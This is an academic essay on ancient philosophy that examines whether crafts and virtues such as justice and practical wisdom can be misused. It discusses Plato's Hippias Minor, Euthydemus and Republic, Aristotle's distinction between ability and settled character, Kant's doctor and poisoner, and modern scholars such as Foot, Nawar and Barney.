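But even if the argument works, it applies only to people who give in to temptation, not to those who deliberately use knowledge for a bad purpose. An expert at measuring pleasures and pains could choose the most painful punishment for his enemy more reliably than anyone else. He would not choose it for himself, because he wants his own life to go well.

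### Assets that harm their owners

In the *Euthydemus*, Socrates begins by telling a boy named Clinias that everyone wants to do well, and they list the good things that might help, among them money, health, good looks, honour, self-control, justice, courage and wisdom. Having these things does people no good unless they use them, just as a carpenter gets no benefit from tools and timber that he never touches. People also have to use them rightly, because using something wrongly is worse than leaving it alone. In carpentry, right use comes from knowledge, and Socrates says that the same is true of money and health.

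Socrates concludes that a foolish man who lacks this knowledge is better off poor than rich and weak than strong, because by doing less he makes fewer mistakes and is less miserable. He would even do better with poor eyesight and hearing. Only wisdom is good in itself. The other supposed goods on the list are worse than their opposites when ignorance guides them, because they enable an ignorant person to do more.

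In the *Hippias Minor*, the more powerful soul is simply the better one. The *Euthydemus* uses a very different standard, by which a fool is better off without money or physical strength. If justice were only a power, then by that standard a fool would be better off without it too.

Socrates uses a similar argument in the *Meno*, after an earlier definition has failed. Meno had proposed that virtue is the power to obtain good things. As Hannan points out, he had to add that one must obtain them virtuously, which makes the definition circular. Socrates then tries the idea that virtue is knowledge:

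1. Virtue is good, so it always benefits people.
2. Health, strength, good looks and wealth sometimes benefit people and sometimes harm them, depending on whether they use them rightly.
3. Qualities of the soul also do harm without understanding. Courage without it is only a kind of boldness.
4. These qualities lead to happiness when wisdom guides them, and to the opposite when folly does.
5. So if virtue is a quality of the soul that always benefits people, it must be wisdom, either wholly or in part.

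Socrates later finds a gap in this argument. A man who has never been to Larissa but has a correct opinion about the way there will guide travellers just as well as someone who knows the road. So correct opinion can also make people use things rightly, at least while they keep it.

### Whether wisdom includes good aims

Both arguments assume that nobody can use wisdom badly. Socrates could make this true by definition, by refusing to call anyone wise who used his knowledge for bad ends. But the puzzle would remain, because someone might know everything a wise person knows but lack good aims, and we could ask about him what Hippias asked about the deliberate wrongdoer.

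In the *Euthydemus*, at least, Socrates has a better answer, because he starts from the claim that all human beings want to be happy. If he is right, people never use wisdom against themselves, but their desire for happiness prevents this, not wisdom itself. Wisdom would serve a desire for misery equally well. A man who wanted to ruin his own life could use knowledge of good and bad to do it thoroughly, whereas an ignorant man with the same wish might become happy by accident.

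These arguments also have little to do with how a person treats others. The foolish rich man in the *Euthydemus* makes himself miserable, and Socrates doesn't ask what he does to his neighbours. If someone knew exactly what makes a life go well, and stolen money could sometimes be part of it, nothing in the *Euthydemus* or the *Meno* would imply that he wouldn't steal. Socrates can rule this out only if injustice always leaves the unjust person worse off. He says so in the *Crito*, argues for it in the *Gorgias*, and spends much of the *Republic* defending it. A reader who rejects this substantial claim about happiness can accept all the rest and still expect some wise people to steal.

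Later in the *Euthydemus*, Socrates tries to say what this wisdom is knowledge of. Knowing how to turn stones into gold would be useless to people who didn't know how to use gold, and so would knowing how to make people immortal if they didn't know how to use immortality. He and Clinias therefore look for a knowledge that covers both making a thing and using it. Generalship doesn't qualify, because generals hand over the cities they capture to statesmen, much as hunters hand over quails to quail-keepers. The art of ruling seems more promising. But it can't just produce wealth or freedom, since these are neither good nor bad without wisdom, so it must make people good. When Socrates asks what they will be good at, the only answer he can find is that they will make other people good, who will do the same for others, and he admits to Crito that he still can't say at what.

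## Aristotle's distinction between an ability and a settled character

In the *Euthydemus*, Socrates looks for a craft or science that nobody could use badly. Aristotle thought that none existed. He agreed with Socrates that a craft enables its owner to produce two opposite results, but he denied that justice is a craft. Socrates had asked Hippias whether justice was a power, knowledge or both. Aristotle answers that it is a *hexis*, a settled state that leads to one kind of action and not to its contrary.

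### Why fire only heats

In Book IX of the *Metaphysics*, as translated in *The Complete Aristotle*, Aristotle divides abilities into those that involve reason and those that don't. A hot thing can only heat, whereas medicine involves reason and can produce both disease and health. Even in a camping refrigerator that uses a gas flame to keep food cold, the flame only heats. The food stays cold because somebody who understood refrigeration arranged the rest.

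Aristotle explains the difference by saying that a craft consists in an account (*logos*) of its subject. A doctor's account of health makes clear what health is and what produces it, and also what disease is, because disease is the lack of health. A doctor who knows that people stay well only as long as they drink enough also knows that he can make a patient ill by withholding water. In Hannan's modern example, someone who can explain how certain chemicals bind to the nervous system could use the explanation to cure a disease or to make a poison. Aristotle adds that the soul starts both processes from the same source.

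The account is about health in its own right and about disease only incidentally, since it explains disease as the absence of health. Aristotle doesn't think this difference is enough to make a doctor heal anyone, even if it implies that medicine favours health.

Socrates supported his claim about crafts with examples and challenged Hippias to find an exception. Aristotle gives a reason to expect none. His reason works very well for sums, because anyone who can show that 3 × 700 is 2,100 has ruled out every other number. It works less well for complicated kinds of harm, because someone who knows how a thing works can usually break it, but not always in the way he wants. A doctor with an account of health knows that a patient without water will fall ill, but a poisoner also wants to know which illness will look natural and how quickly it will kill.

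### What decides between the two results

Three chapters later, Aristotle distinguishes abilities we are born with, like the senses, from those we get by practice, like playing the flute, and those we get by learning, like the crafts. He then asks how an ability for contraries ever produces just one of them.

An ability without reason acts as soon as conditions are right, as when fire touches dry straw and burns it. If medicine worked this way, a doctor who met a patient would make him healthy and ill at the same time, which is impossible. So something other than medicine must determine which he does, and Aristotle says it is desire or deliberate choice. If a doctor is able to act and has a patient in front of him, he will do whichever of the two he decisively wants. Most doctors want to help, but Hannan imagines one who wants there to be fewer people on the planet.

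The argument shows only that something has to settle the matter, and Hannan allows that there could be controlling factors besides the two Aristotle mentions. It is enough for Plato's puzzle that medicine can't settle it.

Socrates mentions wishes in his definition of power, but then compares people only by how much power they have. Aristotle treats the wish as a second cause of action, which can differ between people with the same ability. Socrates argues that when a good soul does disgraceful things, it does them through power and craft. Aristotle can agree, but add that it must also do them because it wishes to. Socrates never asks whether a soul with that wish is still good.

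### Justice as a settled state

Aristotle opens his discussion of justice in Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics* by saying that everyone takes justice to be a state that inclines people to do just things and makes them act justly and wish for what is just. He then says that a single ability or science covers contraries, while a settled state does not. Health, for example, makes a man walk only in a healthy way.

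On this view, the wish to act justly is part of justice, so a just person needs nothing else to make him use his justice well. Socrates also says in the *Gorgias* that a just person never wishes to do injustice, but he tries to establish this by comparing justice with carpentry. Aristotle has a different account of how people become just. In Book II, in a passage that Hannan quotes, he says that knowing has "little or no strength" for the virtues, and that what matters is doing just and temperate things often. A man who pays his debts for years gets used to paying them and, Aristotle thinks, comes to like it. Years of carpentry will make him a better carpenter but no more honest with customers.

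Health is a slightly awkward example, because a man with healthy feet can limp whenever he chooses. Aristotle could repeat his reply that such a man is only mimicking a limp, but that reply doesn't work for a man who cheats his partner on purpose, because he really is cheating. If justice left a just man as free to cheat as health leaves a healthy man to limp, Socrates' argument would succeed.

In the *Topics*, a handbook for debaters, Aristotle comes closest to answering the argument about the clever thief, though he doesn't mention it there. He warns against defining anything blameworthy as an ability, such as defining a thief as someone able to take other people's property in secret. He says we call people bad because of what they choose, and even a god or a good man is able to do bad things. He also argues that every ability is worth having, including the ability to do wrong. This is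 more plausible than it sounds, because a man may need to lie well if a murderer asks where his friend is hiding. Since it isn't worthwhile to be a thief, it follows that being one can't be an ability.

Aristotle's distinction would let Polemarchus accept that the just man is able to steal and still deny that he is "a kind of thief". But Polemarchus would have to give up the idea that justice is itself an ability, and he shows no sign of wanting to.

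In the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle considers the complaint that a person who uses the power of speech unjustly can do great harm. He replies that the same is true of every good thing except virtue, and especially of the most useful ones, such as strength, health, wealth and generalship. Gorgias had defended rhetoric in much the same way, and Socrates in the *Euthydemus* had made such an exception only for wisdom. In the same chapter of the *Rhetoric*, Aristotle says that a man is a sophist because of his choice, not his ability. By that standard, Hippias's many skills would not be enough to make him a sophist.

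Aristotle gives no argument in the *Rhetoric* for excepting virtue from the goods that can be misused. Socrates' discussion of a gang of robbers in *Republic* I makes the exception look doubtful. He argues that the gang could achieve nothing if its members wronged one another, so they must have some justice among themselves. Their fairness in dividing the loot would then help them to rob people. Aristotle would presumably say that men who deal fairly only with their accomplices have a useful habit but not the virtue of justice.

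### Mistakes made on purpose

Aristotle also discusses the voluntary wrongdoer in Book VI of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He says that in a craft, someone who makes mistakes voluntarily is preferable to someone who makes them involuntarily, but that he is less preferable in *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, as in the virtues. Aristotle concludes that practical wisdom, which is excellence in deliberating about how to live, is a virtue and not a craft.

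*Rational Man* loosely paraphrases Aristotle as saying that in the arts a deliberate mistake is much less serious than an involuntary one, and that the reverse is true in the art of living. The claim about the arts can't be right as it stands, because a poisoned patient dies whether the doctor did it on purpose or by accident. Aristotle is comparing the people who make the mistakes. The doctor who poisons on purpose knows more medicine, so he is the better doctor in the same sense that Socrates' runner was the better runner.

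Philippa Foot used the contrast in the twentieth century. She played a central role in reviving Aristotelian virtue ethics, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018). Her essay "Virtues and Vices", as summarized in monkemanx's *Virtues and Vices* (2026), gives the example of someone who misspells a word on a blackboard, perhaps to illustrate a point. If a pupil doubts his ability to spell, he can answer that he made the mistake deliberately. But the same answer makes things worse for a man accused of acting unjustly or like a coward.

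This gives a simple test for whether a word names a skill. Spelling and arithmetic pass it, and justice and good manners fail it.

Socrates could object that the test only records what people like Hippias already believe. Hippias applied it himself when he protested that deliberate wrongdoers were worse, and he still lost the argument. But Aristotle can explain why justice differs from running, which Hippias couldn't. Running slowly on purpose doesn't show that a man has bad legs, whereas cheating on purpose shows what he wishes for, and his wishes are part of what we judge when we ask whether he is just.

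Courage is a harder case, because some murderers are brave. In a passage quoted in *Foot on Courageous Wrongdoers* (2009), Foot compares the murderer's courage to a poison. A substance can be a poison without acting as one in a particular case. (Foxglove, for example, can stop the heart, but doctors have long used an extract of it to treat heart conditions.) Similarly, she says, the murderer's "courage is not operating as a virtue", and this is why people hesitate to call what he did a courageous act.

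Unlike Aristotle, Foot concedes that a person can misuse a virtue. She says that the murderer turns his courage, which is a virtue, to bad ends, although it then stops working as one. This fits how we talk about brave criminals, but it makes courage look like steadiness in danger, which can serve a rescuer or a murderer much as medicine can serve a doctor or a poisoner. Aristotle requires the brave man to face danger because doing so is noble, so for him the murderer has only something that resembles courage.

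### Cleverness and practical wisdom

In the twelfth chapter of Book VI, Aristotle says that virtue makes a person's goal right and practical wisdom gets right what leads to it. Russell (2023) infers that there are two broad ways of acting viciously, since a person may go wrong in his deliberation as well as in his aims. It also follows from Aristotle's claim that someone could be good at working out the means and have a bad goal. Aristotle calls the ability that such a villain has "cleverness".

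Aristotle calls the ability to reach whatever goal one has *deinotes*, cleverness. The word comes from *deinos*, which Socrates used for the "clever" guardian who turned out to be a clever thief. Cleverness deserves praise when the goal is fine, but is mere villainy when the goal is bad. This is why we call both practically wise people and villains clever. Practical wisdom requires cleverness but is not the same thing.

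Aristotle then argues that a wicked person cannot have practical wisdom. When people reason about what to do, they start from a premise of the form "since the best thing to aim at is such and such". Only a good person sees what is really best, because wickedness distorts our view of these starting points. Aristotle calls cleverness, or something very like it, the eye of the soul, and says that it does not reach its proper condition without virtue. Plato uses a similar image in *Republic* VII, where the clever rogue has sharp sight but looks in the wrong direction.

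According to monkemanx, Foot draws a similar contrast but thinks that some people are wise without being clever or well informed. They know what matters in life and make good decisions. This seems true of wisdom in the ordinary sense. Someone may see at once that he ought to help his sick neighbour but be hopeless at finding her a doctor. Aristotle would say that he has a good goal but falls short of practical wisdom, because he can't work out how to achieve that goal.

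### Whether anyone could use justice to act unjustly

Aristotle discusses the misuse of virtue at most length in the *Eudemian Ethics*, the less read of his two main ethical treatises. In the first chapter of its last book, he attacks Socrates' identification of virtue with knowledge. The Greek text is so badly corrupted that every translator has to repair it. Anthony Kenny's version, in Aristotle's *Eudemian Ethics* (2011), differs in several places from H. Rackham's, in *Eudemian Ethics Book 8* (1981), and Hannan makes further repairs.

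Aristotle begins with the eye, which a person can use to see properly or, by squinting, to see a single object as two. Both are uses of the eye as an eye, whereas selling or eating it would be using it only as merchandise or food. Similarly, a person can use his knowledge of spelling to write a word correctly or to misspell it on purpose.

Aristotle also mentions using knowledge "as ignorance", and compares it to dancing girls using their feet as hands. Hannan takes this to be a further case, like selling the eye, though she can't say exactly what it would be. In all three English translations, the phrase describes the deliberate misspelling. On both readings, someone who misspells on purpose uses real knowledge to do it.

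On Hannan's reconstruction, the rest of the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Anyone who has knowledge can use it correctly or use it to make mistakes on purpose.
2. So if the virtues are knowledge, a person could use justice to do injustice, and practical wisdom to act foolishly.
3. Whenever someone misuses any other kind of knowledge, something outside that knowledge is in control and turns it towards the mistake.
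4. So if practical wisdom is knowledge, something must be able to control it in the same way.
5. No knowledge or intelligence is left to do this. Virtue of character can't do it either, because practical wisdom uses that virtue and not the reverse.
6. Perhaps a strong appetite could do it, as seems to happen when people know what is best and give in to temptation.
7. But if a bad appetite can turn wisdom into folly, a good one should be able to turn folly into wisdom, and people could then act wisely out of ignorance.
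8. That is absurd, so nothing controls practical wisdom, and it isn't knowledge.

In the second step Aristotle describes much the same result that Socrates reached in the *Hippias Minor*. The Cambridge translation of the *Eudemian Ethics* (2012) describes the parallel possibility as acting "foolishly on the basis of wisdom". The commentator Michael Woods thought that Aristotle already regards the misuse of justice as absurd and takes it to refute Socrates. Hannan disagrees, because Aristotle says only that *if* this is impossible, the virtues are not knowledge. She thinks he turns to practical wisdom because he can refute the claim that they are knowledge more decisively there. Her reading is fairer to Aristotle, because on Woods's reading he assumes what Plato's Socrates had found hard to establish.

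Aristotle doesn't say clearly here what leads someone to use ordinary knowledge to make mistakes. In the *Metaphysics* it was desire or choice. Kenny and Rackham both take it to be a higher form of knowledge in this passage, as when statesmen at war order doctors to poison the enemy's wells. Hannan accepts that the Greek may mean this, but replies that the higher knowledge is still outside medicine.

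The text is most corrupt at the sixth step, where the manuscripts have a few meaningless letters in Aristotle's description of what appetite does. Hannan restores them as "the practical wisdom of the akratic" (the person who gives in to appetite), so that appetite makes his wisdom reason the opposite way. She admits that this is far from obviously correct and lists four other scholars' suggestions. Kenny omits the letters, so that desire perverts the man himself. Both readings preserve the argument, since the question is still whether appetite can take control of someone's reasoning.

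The seventh step is harder to defend. Aristotle himself says that intemperance can pervert a doctor's medical knowledge, while temperance can't give medical knowledge to someone who has none. If practical wisdom were a kind of knowledge, a bad appetite ought likewise to be able to ruin it but a good appetite couldn't create it, so nobody would act wisely out of ignorance. Aristotle says it would be strange if vice could corrupt a person's reason and virtue could not correct it, but his opponent has no reason to find this any stranger than the case of medicine.

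People sometimes act better than they reason. Hannan mentions Huckleberry Finn, who can't bring himself to turn in a runaway slave and blames himself for weakness, an example that Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder made well known among philosophers. She also mentions Neoptolemus, the young man in Sophocles' *Philoctetes* who lies at Odysseus's urging but ends up telling the truth. Aristotle discusses Neoptolemus elsewhere as a possible case of good weakness of will, though he later denies that it is one. Huck's good feelings don't correct his judgement, because he still thinks he has done wrong, so his case isn't the one Aristotle finds absurd, in which good desire makes an ignorant person judge wisely.

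In Kenny's and Rackham's translations of a line near the end of the chapter, the just man can do everything the unjust man can, whereas in Hannan's the unjust man can do everything the just man can. The standard Greek text adds a small word to get the first sense, and Hannan leaves it out. Her version suits her argument, because medicine gives a doctor abilities that other people lack, while an unjust man is able to pay his debts. But Aristotle then says that inability is contained in ability, which fits Kenny's and Rackham's version better, as does his remark in the *Topics* that a good man is able to do bad things. The choice matters less than it might seem, because even if the just man can do everything the unjust man can, it needn't be his justice that enables him to do wrong.

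Aristotle concludes that people with practical wisdom also have the rest of their soul in good condition. He also concludes that Socrates was right that nothing is stronger than practical wisdom, but wrong to call it knowledge, because it is a virtue and "another type of cognition" (Hannan's translation).

### Explanation or definition

Aristotle says that nobody can misuse practical wisdom, but it isn't obvious whether he has explained this or only defined practical wisdom so that it must be true. For comparison, if we define a genuine banknote as one printed by the mint, it follows that no forger can make one, but not that forgers lack any of the mint's skills.

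Two of Aristotle's arguments in the *Nicomachean Ethics* don't show whether practical wisdom can be misused. The first is that practical wisdom isn't knowledge in the strict sense, because such knowledge consists of demonstrations about things that can't be otherwise, and nobody deliberates about those. The second is that it isn't a craft, because crafts produce things and practical wisdom is about action. But a good memory is neither a demonstration nor a craft, and a person can still use it for bad purposes. Hannan thinks these two arguments, which are neater than the one in the *Eudemian Ethics*, came later.

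The argument about control offers a real explanation of why practical wisdom can't be misused. To misuse a thing, a person needs a purpose that the thing itself doesn't supply. Medical skill doesn't determine whether the doctor heals or kills, so another part of him can decide to use it for killing. If practical wisdom is the part that decides how to use everything else, no other part of the person can decide to misuse it.

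But the same would be true of whatever makes a villain's final decisions. When a tyrant has weighed everything up and decides to murder his brother, his judgement is itself bad, and no higher part of him is misusing it. So being in charge can't be what makes practical wisdom good.

Aristotle must therefore rely on his claim that practical wisdom and virtue of character always go together. He makes this claim in one of the books that the *Eudemian Ethics* shares with the *Nicomachean Ethics*, and Kenny points out that the *Eudemian Ethics*' puzzles about appetite can't arise once we accept it. The argument about control therefore seems more to draw out the claim's consequences than to prove it.

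If practical wisdom is only cleverness in a person with good aims, then Aristotle's claim that only a good person can have it is true by definition. A villain could have all of the wise man's skill, and Plato's puzzle would arise again for cleverness, which is a capacity for opposites. Aristotle would still have gained something, because he has separate names for what the able man and the just man each have, whereas Socrates called both men "good".

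But Aristotle also says that wickedness deceives people about what is worth aiming at. This is a psychological claim that could be false, though it is often right. An embezzler may persuade himself that the firm owes him the money, and after a few years he may be unable to see what is wrong with taking it. If all bad people were like him, a villain could not have practical wisdom, because he would lack knowledge that the good person has.

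A confidence trickster is a harder case. To pass as an old woman's devoted friend for ten years, he has to know each time what a devoted friend would do, and he may judge this better than her real friends. Aristotle could say that the trickster must eventually make a mistake, but Aristotle gives no evidence for this. He could also say that the trickster knows what a friend would do without knowing that it is worth doing. That seems closer to the truth, but if a person can know that it is worth doing only by caring about it, caring is part of what Aristotle means by knowing.

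## Whether a craft favours one of its two uses

Aristotle and the Socrates of the *Hippias Minor* both hold that a craft is neutral between its good and bad uses, and Aristotle's contrast between craft and virtue depends on this premise. Medicine equips a doctor to poison as well as to heal, even if, as Aristotle says, it is knowledge of harm only incidentally.

Two passages in *Republic* I cast doubt on the premise that a craft is equally suited to both its uses, because in them Socrates seems to think that it favours the good one. About a page after concluding that the just man is a thief, he argues that just people can't use justice to make others unjust, and he compares justice with music and horsemanship. Later he says that a true doctor, as a doctor, seeks only the good of the patient.

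### Musicians, horsemen and heat

Polemarchus still believes that justice helps friends and harms enemies, but he now adds that the friends must really be good and the enemies really bad. Socrates asks whether a good man would harm anyone at all. In Plato's text the argument goes like this:

1. Horses become worse as horses when someone harms them, and dogs become worse as dogs.
2. So people become worse in specifically human excellence when someone harms them.
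3. Justice is the specifically human excellence, so people become more unjust when someone harms them.
4. Musicians can't make people unmusical by music, and horsemen can't make people bad with horses by horsemanship.
5. So just people can't make others unjust by justice.
6. It is not the work of heat to chill things, but of its opposite. In the same way, it is not the work of a good man to harm people.
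7. The just man is good, so it is not his work to harm anyone, friend or enemy.

The fourth step is false by the standards of the *Hippias Minor*. A piano teacher who wanted to ruin a rival's pupil could teach the child a cramped hand position and assign pieces that were slightly too hard. She would do this much more effectively than someone who couldn't play. Socrates might answer that she ruins the child by bad teaching, not "by music". But by the same reasoning a guardian doesn't steal by guarding, so the argument that the just man is a kind of thief would fail.

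Aristotle uses heat to illustrate a power that works in only one direction, since heat can warm things but not chill them, and Nawar cites this passage of the *Republic* as a parallel. If justice is like heat, the just man can't use it to harm anyone, but then justice is not much like a craft, since the piano teacher can choose to ruin her pupil.

Socrates also uses "harm" in an unusually narrow sense. Paul Shorey remarks in his notes that the conclusion follows at once if justice is the whole of human excellence, because then only what makes a man less just really harms him. Polemarchus was probably thinking of more ordinary injuries. A broken leg makes a horse a worse horse, but a man may be no less just after an enemy steals his cattle.

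### The doctor who is strictly a doctor

At this point the sophist Thrasymachus interrupts to say that justice is the interest of the stronger, because rulers make laws to suit themselves and call it just to obey them. Socrates objects that rulers sometimes mistakenly make laws that hurt their own interests. Thrasymachus replies that, strictly speaking, no ruler or craftsman makes mistakes. In his view, a man who gets a sum wrong has lost his knowledge at that moment and isn't then a calculator.

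Socrates adopts this strict way of speaking. In *Thrasymachus on Justice, Plato's Republic*, an extract from Jowett's translation, he asks whether the doctor in the strict sense is a healer of the sick or a maker of money, and Thrasymachus answers that he is a healer. Similarly, a pilot is a captain of sailors, and being on the ship doesn't make him a sailor. Socrates then says that medicine exists because the body has needs, but that medicine itself has no defects to correct. It therefore serves the body's interests and not its own. By the same reasoning, a true ruler looks after his subjects.

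Many readers take this argument to be a weak generalization from the doctor and the pilot. Nawar, in *Thrasymachus' Unerring Skill and the Arguments of Republic I*, thinks the argument is more abstract and depends on what Thrasymachus has just said. On this reading, every craft provides something good either for itself or for its object. Thrasymachus holds that crafts are perfect, and a perfect craft can't provide anything good for itself. So every craft provides something good for its object.

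This is valid, but a craft could also benefit other people. Thrasymachus points out that shepherds fatten sheep for their masters' good or their own, not for the sheep's. Some crafts also have objects that nobody could benefit. In the *Charmides*, as Tsouna explains, Socrates says that calculation is about the odd and the even, and it is hard to see how calculating could benefit a number. Nawar suggests that the claim may need to cover only crafts that deal with living things.

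Thrasymachus' strict way of speaking doesn't exclude the poisoner, either. He refuses to call a man a doctor while he is making a mistake, because the man's knowledge has failed him. But a doctor who deliberately poisons a patient still has all his knowledge. Nawar takes Thrasymachus to mean that someone who has a craft would succeed if he tried, and the poisoner meets this condition because he hasn't tried to heal anyone and failed. To exclude him, Socrates needs the separate claim that a doctor is by definition a healer, which Thrasymachus accepts without argument.

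### Earning fees

Socrates answers the objection about shepherds by distinguishing a craft from the other benefits its practitioner gets. A shepherd, as a shepherd, is concerned only with the good of the flock, and he considers the price of mutton as a trader. Each craft has its own product. A pilot's health may improve at sea, but nobody would call navigation a kind of medicine. Doctors earn fees while they heal people, but medicine produces only health, and a doctor who works for nothing still benefits his patients. The fees come from a separate craft of earning pay, which doctors, builders and pilots all practise alongside their own.

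A craft of earning pay is strange because it benefits the person who practises it, which Socrates has just argued crafts don't do, and because he doesn't explain what someone would have to learn in order to master it. Nawar replies that this is a problem for Thrasymachus, who insisted on using terms strictly and regards wages as a benefit. On this reading, Socrates is showing what follows from Thrasymachus's views and needn't believe in such a craft himself.

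The same reasoning can support the claim that poisoning is not a use of medicine. If medicine produces only health, then a death by poisoning must be the product of something else, perhaps a separate craft of poisoning. But anyone who had mastered medicine would already know most of what a poisoner needs to know, so a doctor would be just as able to kill even if we counted the two as separate crafts.

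Socrates then says that nobody is willing to rule for nothing, because ruling benefits the subjects. Rulers need money, honour or a penalty for refusing, and for good people the penalty is being ruled by someone worse. So on his account, even a craft that aims entirely at other people's good doesn't give its owner a reason to practise it, which counts against the idea that a craft makes its owner want to use it well.

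### Reconciling the thief with the doctor

The examples of the guardian and the doctor seem to conflict. If skill at guarding money is also skill at stealing it, then skill at healing should also be skill at poisoning. But if a doctor, as a doctor, only heals, then a guardian, as a guardian, should only guard.

Nawar's chapter on skill and ability lists several possible replies. One is that harming can serve a good purpose. Plato's characters sometimes say that certain sick people are better off dead, and a surgeon may have to cut off a leg to save a life. This reply doesn't cover a doctor who poisons a healthy man for money. Another reply is that Plato doesn't consistently think that crafts are capacities for opposites.

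Socrates may also be showing where other people's assumptions lead in both places. Polemarchus has agreed that justice is a craft, and Thrasymachus has said that crafts are perfect. This reading would explain why Socrates says both things, but it would not settle which of them is true.

Other dialogues don't settle what Plato thought. In the *Gorgias*, Socrates denies that rhetoric and cookery are crafts, apparently because they aim at pleasure and not at anything good. But the *Sophist* lists piracy, enslavement and tyranny as kinds of hunting by force, which seems to be part of a craft. Nawar, citing work by Emily Hulme Kozey, finds the evidence unclear. Socrates also complains in the *Gorgias* that rhetoric has no rational account of what it does. If that is his only real reason for denying that rhetoric is a craft, then a pirate who could explain his methods might be practising a craft.

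Aristotle begins the *Nicomachean Ethics* by saying that every craft seems to aim at some good. Nawar argues that this is much weaker than saying crafts aren't neutral, since Aristotle doesn't require a craftsman to know what is good and lets desire decide which way a craft works. On Nawar's reading, crafts aim at the good mainly in the sense that they are useful and that most people who practise them want something good, so the desire for a good result would belong to most doctors rather than to medicine itself.

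The most promising reply on Nawar's list is that a craft can produce two opposite results and still be directed towards one of them. But it isn't obvious what "directed" means here, since a craft such as medicine has no desires.

### Kant's doctor and poisoner

Immanuel Kant gives the best-known statement of neutrality in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He discusses what he calls imperatives of skill, which tell people how to achieve an end whether or not the end is good. Kant says that the prescriptions a doctor follows to cure a man and those a poisoner follows to be sure of killing him are of equal value, in that each set serves its purpose perfectly. He adds that parents have their children learn many skills, because nobody knows what ends the children will have later, but usually neglect to teach them to judge which ends are worth having.

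Poisoners have standards to meet. In Plato's *Phaedo*, the man who is to give Socrates the hemlock sends him a warning not to talk too much. He says that talking makes people hot, and that people who get hot sometimes have to drink the poison two or three times. If he is right about the heat, this is sound professional advice, and the sort of thing a doctor might know.

But Kant compares the prescriptions rather than the crafts, so someone could agree with him and still say that only the doctor's prescriptions belong to medicine. Suppose a physician who wants to inherit a patient's house tries to kill him with slowly increasing doses of a drug, and tells the family that it is a treatment. Is he practising medicine?

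One reason to say that a physician who poisons a patient is practising medicine is that he relies on his medical training at every stage. He has to choose the dose, predict the symptoms and make them look like those of a natural illness. On the other hand, if a colleague who knew all the facts asked how the treatment was going, the honest answer would be that it was going terribly, even if the poisoning was going well. If the physician got the dose wrong and the patient recovered, he would have failed as a poisoner.

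When a physician uses medical knowledge to kill a patient, it seems most accurate to say that he is doing something other than medicine. Someone could instead call it a wicked exercise of medicine without disagreeing about any of the facts. On either description, the physician's knowledge enables him to kill, and killing the patient is a failure by the standard we use to judge medical treatment.

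### The standard of a craft and the motive of its owner

The *Hippias Minor* already depends on crafts having standards. Socrates says a man who runs slowly on purpose is running badly, which makes sense only if running fast is running well. An archer can miss only if there is something he is supposed to hit. So Socrates' argument requires each craft to favour one of its two uses, in the sense that one counts as doing the thing well, and it also requires the expert to be able to choose the other.

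The example of the thief is different because stealing isn't a failed attempt at guarding. A burglar who gets away with the money has stolen well. A guardian who robs his own storehouse fails at guarding but succeeds at stealing, much as a physician can succeed at poisoning a patient while failing to treat him.

A craft can be called neutral in at least two senses. In the first, neither result is better than the other by the craft's standard. Medicine is not neutral in this sense, because a cure is a success and a death usually isn't. In the second, someone could master the craft without coming to want one result more than the other. Medicine could be neutral in this sense even though it has a clear standard.

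A father who plays chess with his small daughter may want her to win. Chess has a clear standard, since the aim is to checkmate the other player, and he understands it much better than she does. He uses this understanding to find losing moves that don't look ridiculous. Knowing the standard lets him recognise good moves, but it doesn't make him want to play them. Likewise, a physician who wants to harm his patient needs to know what would make the patient better, at least to avoid doing it by accident.

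Nawar makes a similar distinction in a footnote to the paper on Thrasymachus. Asking what a craft is directed towards presumably means setting aside people's motives for taking it up or using it. Socrates' discussion of fees relies on the same idea, since a doctor may work entirely for money and still be judged by whether his patients recover.

When Socrates says that the true doctor seeks the patient's good, he may be describing only the standard of medicine. If so, he is right, and he doesn't contradict what he said about the guardian. But his answer to Thrasymachus is then weaker, because he has shown that ruling well means benefiting one's subjects, not that actual rulers want to benefit them. Thrasymachus was talking mostly about what rulers want, and he could accept that a tyrant rules badly by this standard and still envy him.

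### Whether learning a craft changes what people want

Rachel Barney thinks that a craft gives its practitioners more than knowledge. In *Technê As a Model for Virtue in Plato* (2021), she describes a craft as a "practical identity", a social role that gives people a point of view from which to decide what to do. Someone who becomes a doctor undertakes to be a good one, and so accepts a patient's illness as a reason to act. In her lecture *The End of Craft*, she applies this to dancers, waitresses and firefighters as well as to Plato's examples. On this view, mastering such a practice means making its values one's own and treating its reasons as authoritative.

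Barney thinks that Plato's comparison of craft with virtue in the early dialogues was more of a thought experiment, prompted by the claims of the sophists, but that by the time of the *Republic* he had found in crafts a model of how people can work towards an end without considering their own interests. Most scholars think instead that crafts attracted him mainly as a kind of knowledge, according to the Bryn Mawr Classical Review's notice of *Productive knowledge in ancient philosophy* (2021), the volume containing Barney's chapter. Tsouna finds an idea related to Barney's in the *Charmides*, where Socrates suggests that virtuous people would pursue their goal as single-mindedly and disinterestedly as the best experts do theirs.

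Barney is surely right about many people. A nurse who notices a badly dressed wound at a party will probably want to do something about it, even if she doesn't much like the person. Years of training and practice can make people care about doing a job properly.

But in Barney's account the authority of a craft comes from the practical identity, not from the knowledge. A person could presumably acquire the knowledge without the identity, or lose the identity later. The physician who wants the house may have been devoted to his patients for twenty years. When he decides to kill one of them, he stops treating that patient's health as a reason for anything, but he keeps his knowledge of pharmacology. We could say, and Socrates could agree in his strict way of speaking, that he is no longer really a doctor, but the patient would still be in as much danger as before.

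Barney says virtue would have to be a special kind of craft, a "super-*technê*" whose end is the human good and which directs all other crafts. Rational human beings can't opt out of it as they can opt out of being doctors, and nothing can outweigh the reasons it gives them. This would explain why a man who misspells a word on purpose can still be a good speller, since he has only put aside a role he was free to leave, while a man who cheats on purpose isn't a just man.

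It is less clear whether someone could understand this super-craft and have no wish to practise it. If Barney means only that every rational person *ought* to adopt it, such a person could exist, though he would be making a serious mistake. If Barney means that nobody could understand it without adopting it, the comparison with other crafts can't support the claim, because people can understand medicine or carpentry and still give it up.

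### Declining to use a skill

Philosophers today often use "two-way power" in a slightly different sense. Nawar quotes G. H. von Wright, who held that the ability to do something and the ability to omit it always go together, so that anyone who can read can also refrain from reading. People often trace this idea to Aristotle, but Aristotle's doctor can do two opposite things to a patient, heal him or make him ill. Medical knowledge explains both of these abilities, but not the doctor's ability to do neither, which everyone has.

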